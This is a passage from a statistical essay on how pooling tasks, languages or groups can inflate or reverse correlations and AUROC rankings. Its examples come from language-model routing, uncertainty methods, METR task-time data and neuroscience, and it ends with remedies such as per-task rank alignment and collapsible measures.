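| Spectral concentration, layer 12 | 3% | +0.044 | +0.099 |

Someone who chose a signal by its pooled correlation would keep angular dispersion and discard effective rank, although effective rank has the stronger association within languages.

These are partial Spearman correlations that control for the smaller model's confidence, the number of tokens and how finely words are split into tokens. Within each language, Ogunade ranked all the quantities, regressed the signal and the gain on the three controls, and correlated the residuals. The 15 results were averaged on Fisher's scale. Every language has the same weight, 600 − 3 − 3 = 594, so the standard error is about 1/√(15 × 594), or 0.011. For effective rank, this gives an interval from −0.147 to −0.106. The interval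 does not allow for real differences between languages, and the correlation was negative in only 12 of the 15, so the average for other languages is less certain than the interval suggests.

The formula for splitting Pearson's correlation gives a rough check on these results. About 13 per cent of the gain's variance lies between languages. For angular dispersion, the pooled value implies a between-language correlation of about 0.87, so languages with more dispersed activations tended to gain more from the larger model. For effective rank, the within-language term is −0.116 and the between-language term is at most √(0.04 × 0.126), or 0.071. The pooled correlation should therefore be at most −0.045, but Ogunade found −0.009.

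The formula is not exact for partial rank correlations, but the controls may explain most of the discrepancy. Effective rank depends partly on the length of the example. Once a pooled regression removes the effect of length, much more than 4 per cent of the remaining variance may lie between languages. Researchers who use controls should therefore calculate the between-group share both before and after applying them.

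Ogunade also tested whether a larger between-language share goes with more inflation from pooling. Over 27 combinations of model, layer and statistic, the correlation was 0.415, but its interval ran from −0.031 to 0.737. It was 0.917 for one model and 0.133 for each of the other two. This is not surprising, because the effect of pooling also depends on the outcome's between-language share and on how the language averages correlate. The ranking of the statistics by between-language share was more stable across models. Angular dispersion had the largest share in all three (48 to 58 per cent, averaged over layers) and effective rank the smallest (8 to 15 per cent).

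Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney described a similar pair of errors in 2021, in *Post-mortem on a Deep Learning Contest*. Using neural networks from a contest on predicting test accuracy, they compared measures of the weights' overall size with measures of how variation in the weight matrices is distributed. The size measures did well over all networks together but could do poorly among networks with the same number of layers. The distribution measures showed the reverse pattern, doing well at a fixed depth but sometimes poorly when depths were mixed.

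### From a correlation to a routing rule

Within a language, a signal may correlate differently with different outcomes. Effective rank correlated at −0.127 with the gain in probability, but at −0.027 with whether the larger model corrected or spoiled the answer. For the smaller model's confidence, the two correlations were 0.003 and −0.099. The larger model's probability for the correct label can rise or fall a good deal without changing the answer. The larger model corrected 25 per cent of answers, spoiled 11 per cent and did not change whether the rest were correct.

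Ogunade then trained routers on ten languages and tested them on an eleventh, leaving out the four languages in which the smaller model did no better than chance. The smaller model alone was right on 42.6 per cent of examples and the larger one on 57.7 per cent.

| Share of examples sent to the larger model | Chosen at random | By confidence | By geometry | By both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45.7% | 46.6% | 46.8% | 47.2% |
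| 40% | 48.6% | 50.6% | 50.4% | 50.8% |
| 60% | 51.9% | 54.3% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| 80% | 54.8% | 56.4% | 55.9% | 56.5% |

None of these accuracies is higher than that of always using the larger model, and Ogunade concludes that routing was not worthwhile. Routing with advance knowledge of the outcomes could have reached 68.8 per cent, so routing with these signals missed most of the possible benefit.

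This conclusion is too strong for someone who lacks the compute to run the larger model on every input. If they can run it on 60 per cent of the examples, using both signals to choose which ones gains 2.6 percentage points over choosing at random, while using confidence alone gains 2.4 points. The smaller model provides confidence with no extra computation. The geometry statistics came from models with the same number of layers and the same width as the larger model, so computing them would take about as much compute as running the larger model.

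### Students' web searches

Pooling can also inflate predictions about people. Konca and Mehler (2026), in *What Do Digital Traces Predict?*, used records of students' web searches to predict how well they would answer four questions. One was about the health risks of mobile phone masts and another about whether drinks cartons can be recycled. The data covered 527 sessions by 424 students. Konca and Mehler computed 17 linguistic measures of the pages each student had visited, such as cohesion and vocabulary, and trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict the scores that raters gave the written answers. They then evaluated the same predictions in two ways:

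| Score | Pooled Spearman | Mean within-task Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 0.415 | 0.015 |
| Coherence | 0.150 | −0.047 |
| General quality | 0.126 | −0.029 |

Students visit different pages for different questions, and the average score differs between questions. A model can therefore use the pages visited to predict each question's average score without learning which students did well. Testing the model only on new students did not prevent this, because they answered the same four questions as the students in the training data.

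The pooled correlation was significantly higher than the within-task correlation in 525 of 576 combinations of features, models, scores and test procedures, with a median gap of 0.169. These combinations share the same students, so they provide far fewer than 576 independent confirmations, but they show that the gap did not depend on one particular choice of model.

Konca and Mehler next standardised the outcomes within each question and retrained the models. The median gap fell to 0.008, and the gap for factual correctness in the table fell from 0.400 to 0.024. This is expected, because the between-task term in the formula for Pearson's correlation vanishes when every task has the same average outcome. But standardising requires the scores for each question, so it cannot help predict the raw scores on a question nobody has answered yet.

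Web searches may still contain information about correctness, despite the correlation of 0.015. The two best results from browsing data alone were within-task correlations of 0.25 and 0.23 with standardised factual correctness. These are probably too high, since they are the best of a very large number of results. When Konca and Mehler left the question being tested out of the training data, the same two methods reached only −0.02 and 0.00, so what the models had learned about students apparently applied only to the questions they were trained on.

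### Transfer between languages

In cross-lingual transfer, a developer trains a model in one language and uses it in another that has no training data. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (Idris, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) tests whether a model's activations can help choose the training language. One of its signals, the cosine gap, measures how much more similar the activations are for a sentence and its translation than for an average pair of sentences from the two languages.

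In one test, researchers trained three models to find names and dates in text. They trained each model in one of 12 African languages and tested it in the other 11, which gave 132 language pairs per model. The F1 score combines the share of names the model found with the share of its answers that were right.

| Model | Correlation of cosine gap with F1 | Average cosine gap | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
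| AfriBERTa | +0.60 | 0.035 | 0.35 |
| AfroXLM-R | +0.37 | 0.010 | 0.55 |
| Serengeti | +0.51 | 0.004 | 0.52 |
| All three pooled | −0.18 | | |

This is Simpson's paradox in the strict sense. AfriBERTa has by far the largest average gap and the lowest average score, so when it is pooled with the other two models, a larger gap tends to go with worse transfer. A developer who relied on the pooled correlation would pick training languages with a small gap, which tend to be the worse choices for each of the three models.

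Idris and colleagues recommend separate correlations for each model, but choosing a training language requires a narrower comparison, because the developer already knows which language the model has to work in (the target language). The 132 pairs for one model mix 12 target languages, and some are harder than others whatever the training language. These differences in difficulty may also account for part of the positive correlations. Scores were 25 to 27 per cent higher for target languages that the model had seen in its original training than for those it had not.

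The researchers also held the target language fixed and checked whether the training language with the largest cosine gap was the best one for that target. This was true for six of the 12 targets with AfriBERTa, four with Serengeti and three with AfroXLM-R. Random choice would be right for about one of the 12 targets on average, and for three or more about 9 per cent of the time. The signal is therefore clearly useful for AfriBERTa, but the result for AfroXLM-R could be luck.

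### Differences between children and within each child

Brain researchers often compare people's average brain activity with their average performance and infer what happens in one person's brain from moment to moment. Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonergodicity and Simpson’s paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, tested this inference with brain scans of 4,423 children aged 9 or 10. The children pressed a button to show which way an arrow pointed, but had to hold back when a stop signal appeared. Each child did 360 trials, 60 with a stop signal.

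The study does not pool the trials of all children. It compares associations between children's averages with associations across the trials of each child, which correspond to the between-task and within-task correlations. Several of these had opposite signs:

| Measure | Association with brain activity between children | Association within each child |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to stop | Negative in most brain networks | Positive in several, including five where it was negative between children |
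| Deliberate delay before responding | Positive in all 14 networks | Mostly negative |
| Reaction time without a stop signal | Positive in the default mode network | Negative in the default mode network |

Children who stopped more slowly on average had less activity in five brain networks, but within a child, activity in those networks was higher on slower trials. Mistry and colleagues suggest that a child who struggles to stop makes more effort on that trial. Someone might propose a treatment that reduces activity in these networks because slow trials show more of it. The averages across children would make that treatment look misguided, but they can't show whether it would work.

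Two features of the method make the reversals less clear-cut than they look. First, the two analyses do not measure exactly the same thing. Between children, the researchers used the difference in activity between successful stops and ordinary responses, whereas within each child they related the scanner signal to changes from trial to trial. Second, the time needed to stop is estimated with a statistical model, because a child who stops successfully makes no response that could be timed.

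Mistry and colleagues address both concerns. They tried three other measures of average brain activity, and the two kinds of analysis still disagreed for every behavioural measure. Reaction time, which they observed directly, also gave different results between and within children. However, many of the associations are small. The brain maps include between-child correlations as low as 0.05. A sample this large can detect a correlation of that size, but it explains only 0.25% of the variance.

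The average within-child association also hides differences between children. The researchers grouped the children by whether their expectation of a stop signal rose or fell as the number of trials without one grew. In the frontoparietal and default mode networks, activity increased with stopping time in one group and decreased in the other. A within-person average can therefore misdescribe individual people, just as a mean within-task correlation can hide correlations of opposite sign in different tasks.

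### Confidence as a trait of the model

Stated confidence can differ more between models than between right and wrong answers. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten answers to a question about happiness, from writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The models had to match each answer to its writer and state a confidence from 0 to 100. The next table combines the four versions of the test in which the models chose among these three writers.

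| Model | Mean confidence | Correct matches | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62 | 68% | −0.02 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 68 | 87% | +0.12 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73 | 34% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 29% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88 | 22% | +0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88 | 73% | −0.14 |

Lee argues that stated confidence predicts which model gave an answer much better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. The paper's means and standard deviations support this. They imply that about 60 per cent of the variance in confidence lies between models, while correctness accounts for only about 8 per cent, even when all six models are pooled.

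The same figures give a pooled correlation between confidence and correctness of about −0.29, compared with about −0.10 within models. Most of the negative pooled correlation therefore arises because GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 were very confident and usually wrong. If a company used all six models and sent every answer with a confidence below 70 to a human checker, the checker would mainly see answers from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which were right more often than most of the other models.

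These results come from only three short texts, chosen because the youngest writer sounds the oldest. Each model judged the same texts repeatedly, so even the within-model correlations may reflect differences between the texts. For example, a model that was always confident and always wrong about the ice-hockey fan's age would show a negative correlation, even if its confidence predicted accuracy on other questions.

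### Human task time and three test suites

A low correlation within groups does not always mean that pooling created the overall one. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, measures progress by how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that models can complete. Its 2025 study used 170 tasks from three suites. The models' average success rate fell as human time rose, and the logarithm of human time accounted for 83 per cent of the variance in success rates (R² = 0.83).

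A commenter on the LessWrong forum calculated R² separately for each suite and found much lower values. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* gives the number and length of the tasks. The last column shows what R² would be if the suites differed only in their range of task lengths.

| Suite | Tasks | Human time | R² within the suite | R² expected from the range alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (single steps) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | 0.27 | 0.27 |
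| HCAST (software tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 7 | About 8 hours | 0.01 | 0 |

The expected values follow from the definition of R². If success changes by b for each doubling of human time, V is the variance of human time measured in doublings, and s² is the variance that time does not explain, then

R² = b²V / (b²V + s²).

When all tasks in a suite take nearly the same time, V and R² are both close to zero, even if task length strongly affects success in general. RE-Bench is such a suite, and its R² would be unreliable anyway because it has only seven tasks. The values in the last column are calculated from an overall R² of 0.83, assuming that b and s² are the same in every suite and that task lengths are spread evenly over each suite's range on a logarithmic scale.

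The low figure for SWAA is therefore not evidence against METR's result. HCAST's figure is lower than its range of task lengths alone would predict, so either its tasks are closer together in length than this rough calculation assumes, or success on them depends more on factors other than length. According to the same commenter, HCAST's figure falls further, to 0.41, without the 21 tasks whose human time was only an estimate.

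The slope is a better test of whether pooling created the relation, because a narrow range of task lengths lowers R² but does not systematically flatten the slope. If the relation came only from differences between suites in average length and average success, the slope within a suite would be close to zero. A comment on the forum post *How to game the METR plot* reports that success falls by 7.2 percentage points per doubling of human time over all tasks and by 7.7 points within HCAST. So longer tasks are also harder for models within HCAST, although human time predicts success on an individual HCAST task much less accurately than the R² of 0.83 suggests.

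Even a suite may be too broad a group. By March 2026, METR was using about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). If some families are both longer and harder for unrelated reasons, a suite could show a relation between length and difficulty that does not hold within any family. Each family has between one and 20 tasks, so many are too small to check separately.

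Pooling different kinds of work can also hide the effect of task length. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that the tasks models can complete are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work, partly because the models perceive screens poorly. A model that completes half of one-hour software tasks would complete half of the visual tasks that take a person only 36 to 90 seconds. So it would usually fail a five-minute visual task but succeed at a 20-minute software task. In a collection that mixed the two, the time a task takes a person would predict success less well than it does within either kind.

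## Ranking two signals on a benchmark that mixes tasks

On a benchmark with several tasks, the mix of tasks can determine which of two signals has the higher pooled AUROC. A signal can have the higher AUROC in every task and still have the lower pooled AUROC, because many of the pairs in a pooled AUROC combine a success from one task with a failure from another. The tasks in such comparisons are usually whole benchmarks or other large groups of questions, with one attempt per question, so even the within-task AUROC compares signal values from different questions.

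### Winning every task but losing overall

Movahhedrad and colleagues constructed an example with three tasks, each with a success rate of 50 per cent. Signal A is 4 for failures and 5 for successes on the first task, 8 and 9 on the second, and 12 and 13 on the third. Like the earlier score whose values fall in a separate range for each task, it ranks the success above the failure in all same-task pairs but in only half of the cross-task pairs.

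Let q_i be the share of attempts that come from task i. Because the success rates are equal, a random success and a random failure come from the same task with probability Σq_i², so

AUROC_A = Σq_i² + ½(1 − Σq_i²) = ½ + ½Σq_i².

In every task, signal B is 0 for a failure. For a success, it is 1 with probability 17/24 and −1 otherwise. Its AUROC is therefore 17/24, or 0.708, in every task and every mix of tasks.

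| Shares of the three tasks | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.000 | 0.708 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.750 | 0.708 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.720 | 0.708 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.690 | 0.708 |
| Equal shares | 0.667 | 0.708 |

Signal A wins in each task and in every mix of two tasks, even with equal shares, which are its worst case for two tasks. But it loses when all three tasks have similar shares. A researcher who checked every task and every pair of tasks would miss this. Movahhedrad and colleagues prove that, for any number of tasks K and any m below K, one signal can win in every mix of up to m tasks and lose when all K have equal shares. In their version with equal margins, the signal loses by (1/m − 1/K)/4. That is 0.04 for the three tasks above (m = 2, K = 3), but only 0.003 for m = 9 and K = 10.

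The tasks in this example are equally difficult, so signal B wins only because its values mean the same thing in every task. In real data, a signal can also win the cross-task comparisons by tracking difficulty. For example, a baseline that uses only the question would do worse than almost any useful signal within tasks but could do better than many of them on the pooled benchmark.

### How the proportions decide the winner

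With two tasks and success rates of 50 per cent, the first signal's overall lead in AUROC is

q₁² × (lead in task 1) + q₂² × (lead in task 2) + 2q₁q₂ × (average lead in cross-task pairs).

Suppose the first signal leads by 0.04 in task 1 and by 0.09 in task 2, but trails by 0.10 in cross-task pairs. If task 1 supplies 90 per cent of the attempts, the first signal leads overall by 0.015. It trails by 0.018 if the tasks supply equal shares, and leads by 0.055 if task 1 supplies only 10 per cent. Some mix of the two tasks will reverse the ranking whenever the cross-task deficit exceeds the geometric mean of the two within-task leads, which here is √(0.04 × 0.09) = 0.06. When the within-task leads are small, a small cross-task deficit can therefore reverse the ranking.

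The proportions can also change because the model improves. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, study programs that check one of two conditions for success. On GSM8K, for instance, an answer has to be correct and appear in the required format, and one program checks only the format. The groups are then two kinds of failure: answers in the wrong format and answers in the right format with the wrong result. If q is the share of failures of the second kind, then

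AUROC = (1 − q) × (AUROC against the first kind) + q × (AUROC against the second kind).

Training raised q, the share of failures that were correctly formatted, from 0.16 to 0.96, because the model learned the format faster than the mathematics. The checker's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although it still ranked successes above wrongly formatted answers more than 99 per cent of the time. A perfect format checker's AUROC would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.52, since it cannot distinguish right results from wrong ones when both are correctly formatted.

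The same shift can reverse a ranking. In another of their tests, a learned checker had an AUROC of 0.966 against the kind of failure it was meant to detect and 0.519 against the other kind. A perfect checker would have AUROCs of 1 and 0.5, respectively. The learned checker therefore has the higher overall AUROC when q, the share of failures that are of the other kind, exceeds 0.034/(0.034 + 0.019), or 0.64. The actual share was 0.97, which gave the learned checker an overall AUROC of 0.532, compared with 0.515 for the perfect checker. The ranking did not reverse on GSM8K, because the learned checker's AUROC against the other kind of failure was slightly below 0.5.

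### Thirty-five uncertainty methods

To find out whether rankings of real signals reverse, Movahhedrad and colleagues reanalysed published results for the language model Stable LM 2 12B. The data contain 11,019 answers from four benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), CoQA (questions about a story), GSM8K and TriviaQA. Each answer has scores from 35 uncertainty methods, which should be higher for wrong answers. The researchers compared all 595 pairs of methods, using about half the data to choose mixes and the rest to test them.

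In the test half, one method beat the other on all four benchmarks in 239 pairs. In 66 of these pairs (28 per cent), that method lost under some mix of the benchmarks. Mixing two benchmarks was enough to produce each reversal, so none required three, unlike the reversal in the three-task example.

The 28 per cent figure includes any mix, however unlikely in practice. The next table shows the five largest reversals the researchers found in the first half of the data, among pairs that met their conditions for a clear winner. The leads come from the test half, and each mix is split roughly equally between the two benchmarks named. Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the activations are, and CCP uses token probabilities. Most of the other methods measure how much several sampled answers differ.

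| First method and its rival | Benchmarks in the mix | Lead with four equal shares | Lead in the mix, published labels | Lead in the mix, looser rules | Lead in the mix, AlignScore labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, Mahalanobis distance | MMLU, CoQA | +0.15 | −0.12 | +0.22 | +0.31 |
| Sequence probability, NLI degree | GSM8K, TriviaQA | +0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| ROUGE-L similarity, normalised entropy | CoQA, GSM8K | +0.02 | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
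| CCP, NLI eccentricity | GSM8K, TriviaQA | +0.04 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| NLI eccentricity, Jaccard eigenvalue | CoQA, GSM8K | −0.01 | −0.11 | +0.01 | +0.07 |

The benchmarks start with equal shares of the questions. In the first four pairs, 9 to 29 per cent of the questions would have to move from some benchmarks to others before the first method trailed the second by 0.01. Shifts that large are plausible when a benchmark's mix of tasks differs from actual use. In the fifth pair, the first method no longer won every benchmark in the test half.

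The last three columns differ only in how they label answers as correct. In the published CoQA labels, an answer is correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer, so a missing article or a different capital letter makes it wrong. The looser rules accept answers that share enough words with the reference, and AlignScore automatically measures how well an answer agrees with the reference. The looser rules changed 676 of the 2,000 CoQA labels, but at most 28 on any other benchmark.

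Of the five pairs, the three that include CoQA changed sign and the other two did not. Differences in difficulty probably explain this. With the published labels, 63 per cent of CoQA answers are wrong, compared with 43 to 46 per cent on the other benchmarks. If the looser rules only turned wrong answers into right ones, CoQA's error rate falls to about 29 per cent, making it the easiest benchmark instead of the hardest. A method that generally assigns higher uncertainty to CoQA answers would then gain from the published labels and lose from the looser ones.

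Across the whole collection, the first half of the data had 62 reversals among methods that won every benchmark. With the published labels, 55 of these also appeared at the same mixes in the test half, but only 20 did with AlignScore and 13 with the looser rules. If we also require the method to win all four benchmarks in the test half, the counts fall to 40, 0 and 9. Other mixes might produce reversals with the new labels, so these counts may be too low. But many of the original reversals clearly depend on how strictly CoQA answers were marked.

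### Steadier results for images

Movahhedrad and colleagues also tested four confidence scores for an image classifier, ResNet-50, on pictures with 15 types of corruption, such as blur, noise and snow. They grouped the corruptions into four families and compared six pairs of scores at three levels of severity, which gave 18 comparisons. In 15 of them, one score did better than the other in every family. In all 15, the same score also did better on separate test images in every possible mix of families.

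With all 15 corruption types as separate groups, 14 comparisons had a score that won every group. Ten of these winners also won in every mix, one lost by at least 0.05 in some mix, and three cases remained unresolved. The unresolved cases reflect the limits of the search. The researchers could check only mixes built from two, three or four equal parts, and then used a bound to cover the mixes in between. If the smallest lead found with m parts is γ and the largest lead in any single group is b, the lead in every mix is at least

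(mγ − b)/(m − 1).

With γ = 0.02 and b = 0.10, a search with 40 parts guarantees a lead of at least 0.018 everywhere, while one with four parts guarantees only −0.007, which does not rule out a reversal.

The classifier's error rate ranged from 25 per cent for mild changes in brightness to 93 per cent for severe impulse noise, so large differences in difficulty were evidently not enough to cause many reversals. The results were probably steadier because all four scores come from the same final outputs of the classifier, so a corruption shifts them in similar ways. The 35 language-model methods include token probabilities, distances between activations and disagreement among samples, which can shift quite differently from one benchmark to another. A reversal is probably most likely when a researcher compares signals of different kinds.

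### Aligning scores within each task

Per-task rank alignment replaces each score with its percentile among earlier scores from the same task. A score of 0.7 becomes 0.80 if 80 per cent of that task's earlier scores were lower. Provided the transformation creates no new ties, it changes only comparisons between tasks and preserves the order and AUROC within each task.

If the alignment is exact, a signal that outperforms another in every task also outperforms it in every mix, because all tasks then have the same distribution of scores. An attempt in the top tenth of its own task would also be in the top tenth of any other, so comparisons across tasks depend only on how the signal ranks attempts within tasks and on the tasks' success rates. Movahhedrad and colleagues calculated the percentiles from the first half of the language-model data and applied them to the second half, which removed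 all 66 reversals.

Alignment did not work as well in the smaller test with Qwen3-1.7B. One of the four methods that won every benchmark in the first half of the data trailed by 0.037 on a mix of GSM8K and TriviaQA. After alignment it still trailed by 0.026, though the interval (−0.056 to 0.005) includes zero. Percentiles estimated from a few hundred answers are imprecise, and the within-task leads may also change in new data.

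Alignment also discards real differences in difficulty. Suppose a signal scores every success above every failure across all tasks, so its pooled AUROC is 1. Half the attempts come from tasks with a success rate of 90 per cent and half from tasks with a success rate of 10 per cent. After alignment, the median attempt on an easy task, which is a success, has the same percentile as the median attempt on a hard task, which is a failure, and the pooled AUROC falls to 0.68. If a developer sends the lower half of the aligned scores to a human checker, the checker receives half the attempts from each task. Most of the easy-task attempts sent are successes, while many failures on the hard tasks go unchecked.

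A deployed system can align scores if it knows which task each input belongs to and has enough earlier scores from that task. It does not need to know which attempts succeeded. With 1,000 earlier scores, all the estimated percentiles are within about 4 points of their true values with 95 per cent confidence; with 100, the margin is about 14 points. This assumes that new inputs to the task resemble the earlier ones. Alignment does not help in choosing among attempts at one task, because it does not change their order. It is most useful when one threshold is applied to several tasks whose scores differ mainly in scale.

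If the developer has labels, it may be better to compute each answer's percentile relative to only the correct answers to the same task. The pooled AUROC then equals the average of the within-task AUROCs, weighted by each task's share of the failures, and would stay at 1 in the example above. This method removed 65 of the 66 reversals.

### Averages over tasks and measures that collapse

The average of the within-task AUROCs leaves out cross-task comparisons, so a signal with the higher AUROC in every task also has the higher average. In the three-task example, the averages are 1 for signal A and 0.708 for signal B, while the pooled values are 0.667 and 0.708. Signal A is the better choice for a developer who reviews the least promising answers within each task, but signal B is better if all answers go into a single queue and the three tasks are about equally common. *The Population and Personalized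 AUCs* similarly distinguishes a medical marker's AUROC over a whole population from its AUROC within clusters, which can lead to different judgements of the marker.

When each signal is better on some of the tasks, the ranking still depends on the task mix even after averaging within-task AUROCs. In the language-model data, the better method depended on the mix in 422 of the 595 pairs, and alignment reduced this only to 347. For most of those 347 pairs, the researcher has to decide how much each benchmark matters, whichever AUROC they report.

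Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its value for a whole population is a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026) calls the measure directly collapsible if the weights are the subgroups' shares of the population. The odds ratio is not collapsible. In an example from *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023), a drug has an odds ratio of 0.166 among men and 0.167 among women, but 0.26 in both groups combined.

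The AUROC is not collapsible either. Signal A has an AUROC of 1 in every task but 0.667 overall. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) points out that a prediction error belongs to a single observation, whereas the AUROC requires pairs. Merging two tasks creates new pairs, each with one observation from each task, without adding any observations.

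In *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, Sudjianto and Liu use six predictions in two clusters to illustrate how the AUROC behaves. In the first cluster, the positives score 0.9 and 0.8 and the negative scores 0.4. In the second, the positive scores 0.6 and the negatives score 0.7 and 0.3.

| Measure | First cluster | Second cluster | Both together |
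|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Brier score | 0.070 | 0.247 | 0.158 |

The overall Brier score is the average of the two clusters' scores, so a signal with the better Brier score in every task also has the better score in every mix. Log loss, which penalises confident errors more heavily, averages in the same way.

To use the Brier score, a researcher must first convert signals such as entropy or effective rank into probabilities. The score also rewards knowing how difficult each task is. With equal numbers of attempts at tasks with success rates of 90 and 10 per cent, always predicting the task's success rate gives a Brier score of 0.09, which is better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50 per cent. Using a collapsible measure prevents reversals but does not show whether a signal can distinguish attempts at the same task.

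Some researchers report pooled and within-group figures side by side. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) does this for predictions of patients' age group and self-reported race from breast-tissue samples, which it divides into ten clusters. Every cluster contained at least two of the classes to be predicted, so the gap between the two figures cannot come from dropping cases. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single figure for each group that takes into account how its members rank against members of other groups. This figure showed differences between groups in a model of cardiovascular risk that the within-group figures did not show.

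A fuller option is to publish the AUROC of each task's successes against each task's failures, along with each task's success rate. Readers can then calculate the pooled AUROC for their own mix of tasks without new data. Four tasks require 16 AUROCs per signal.
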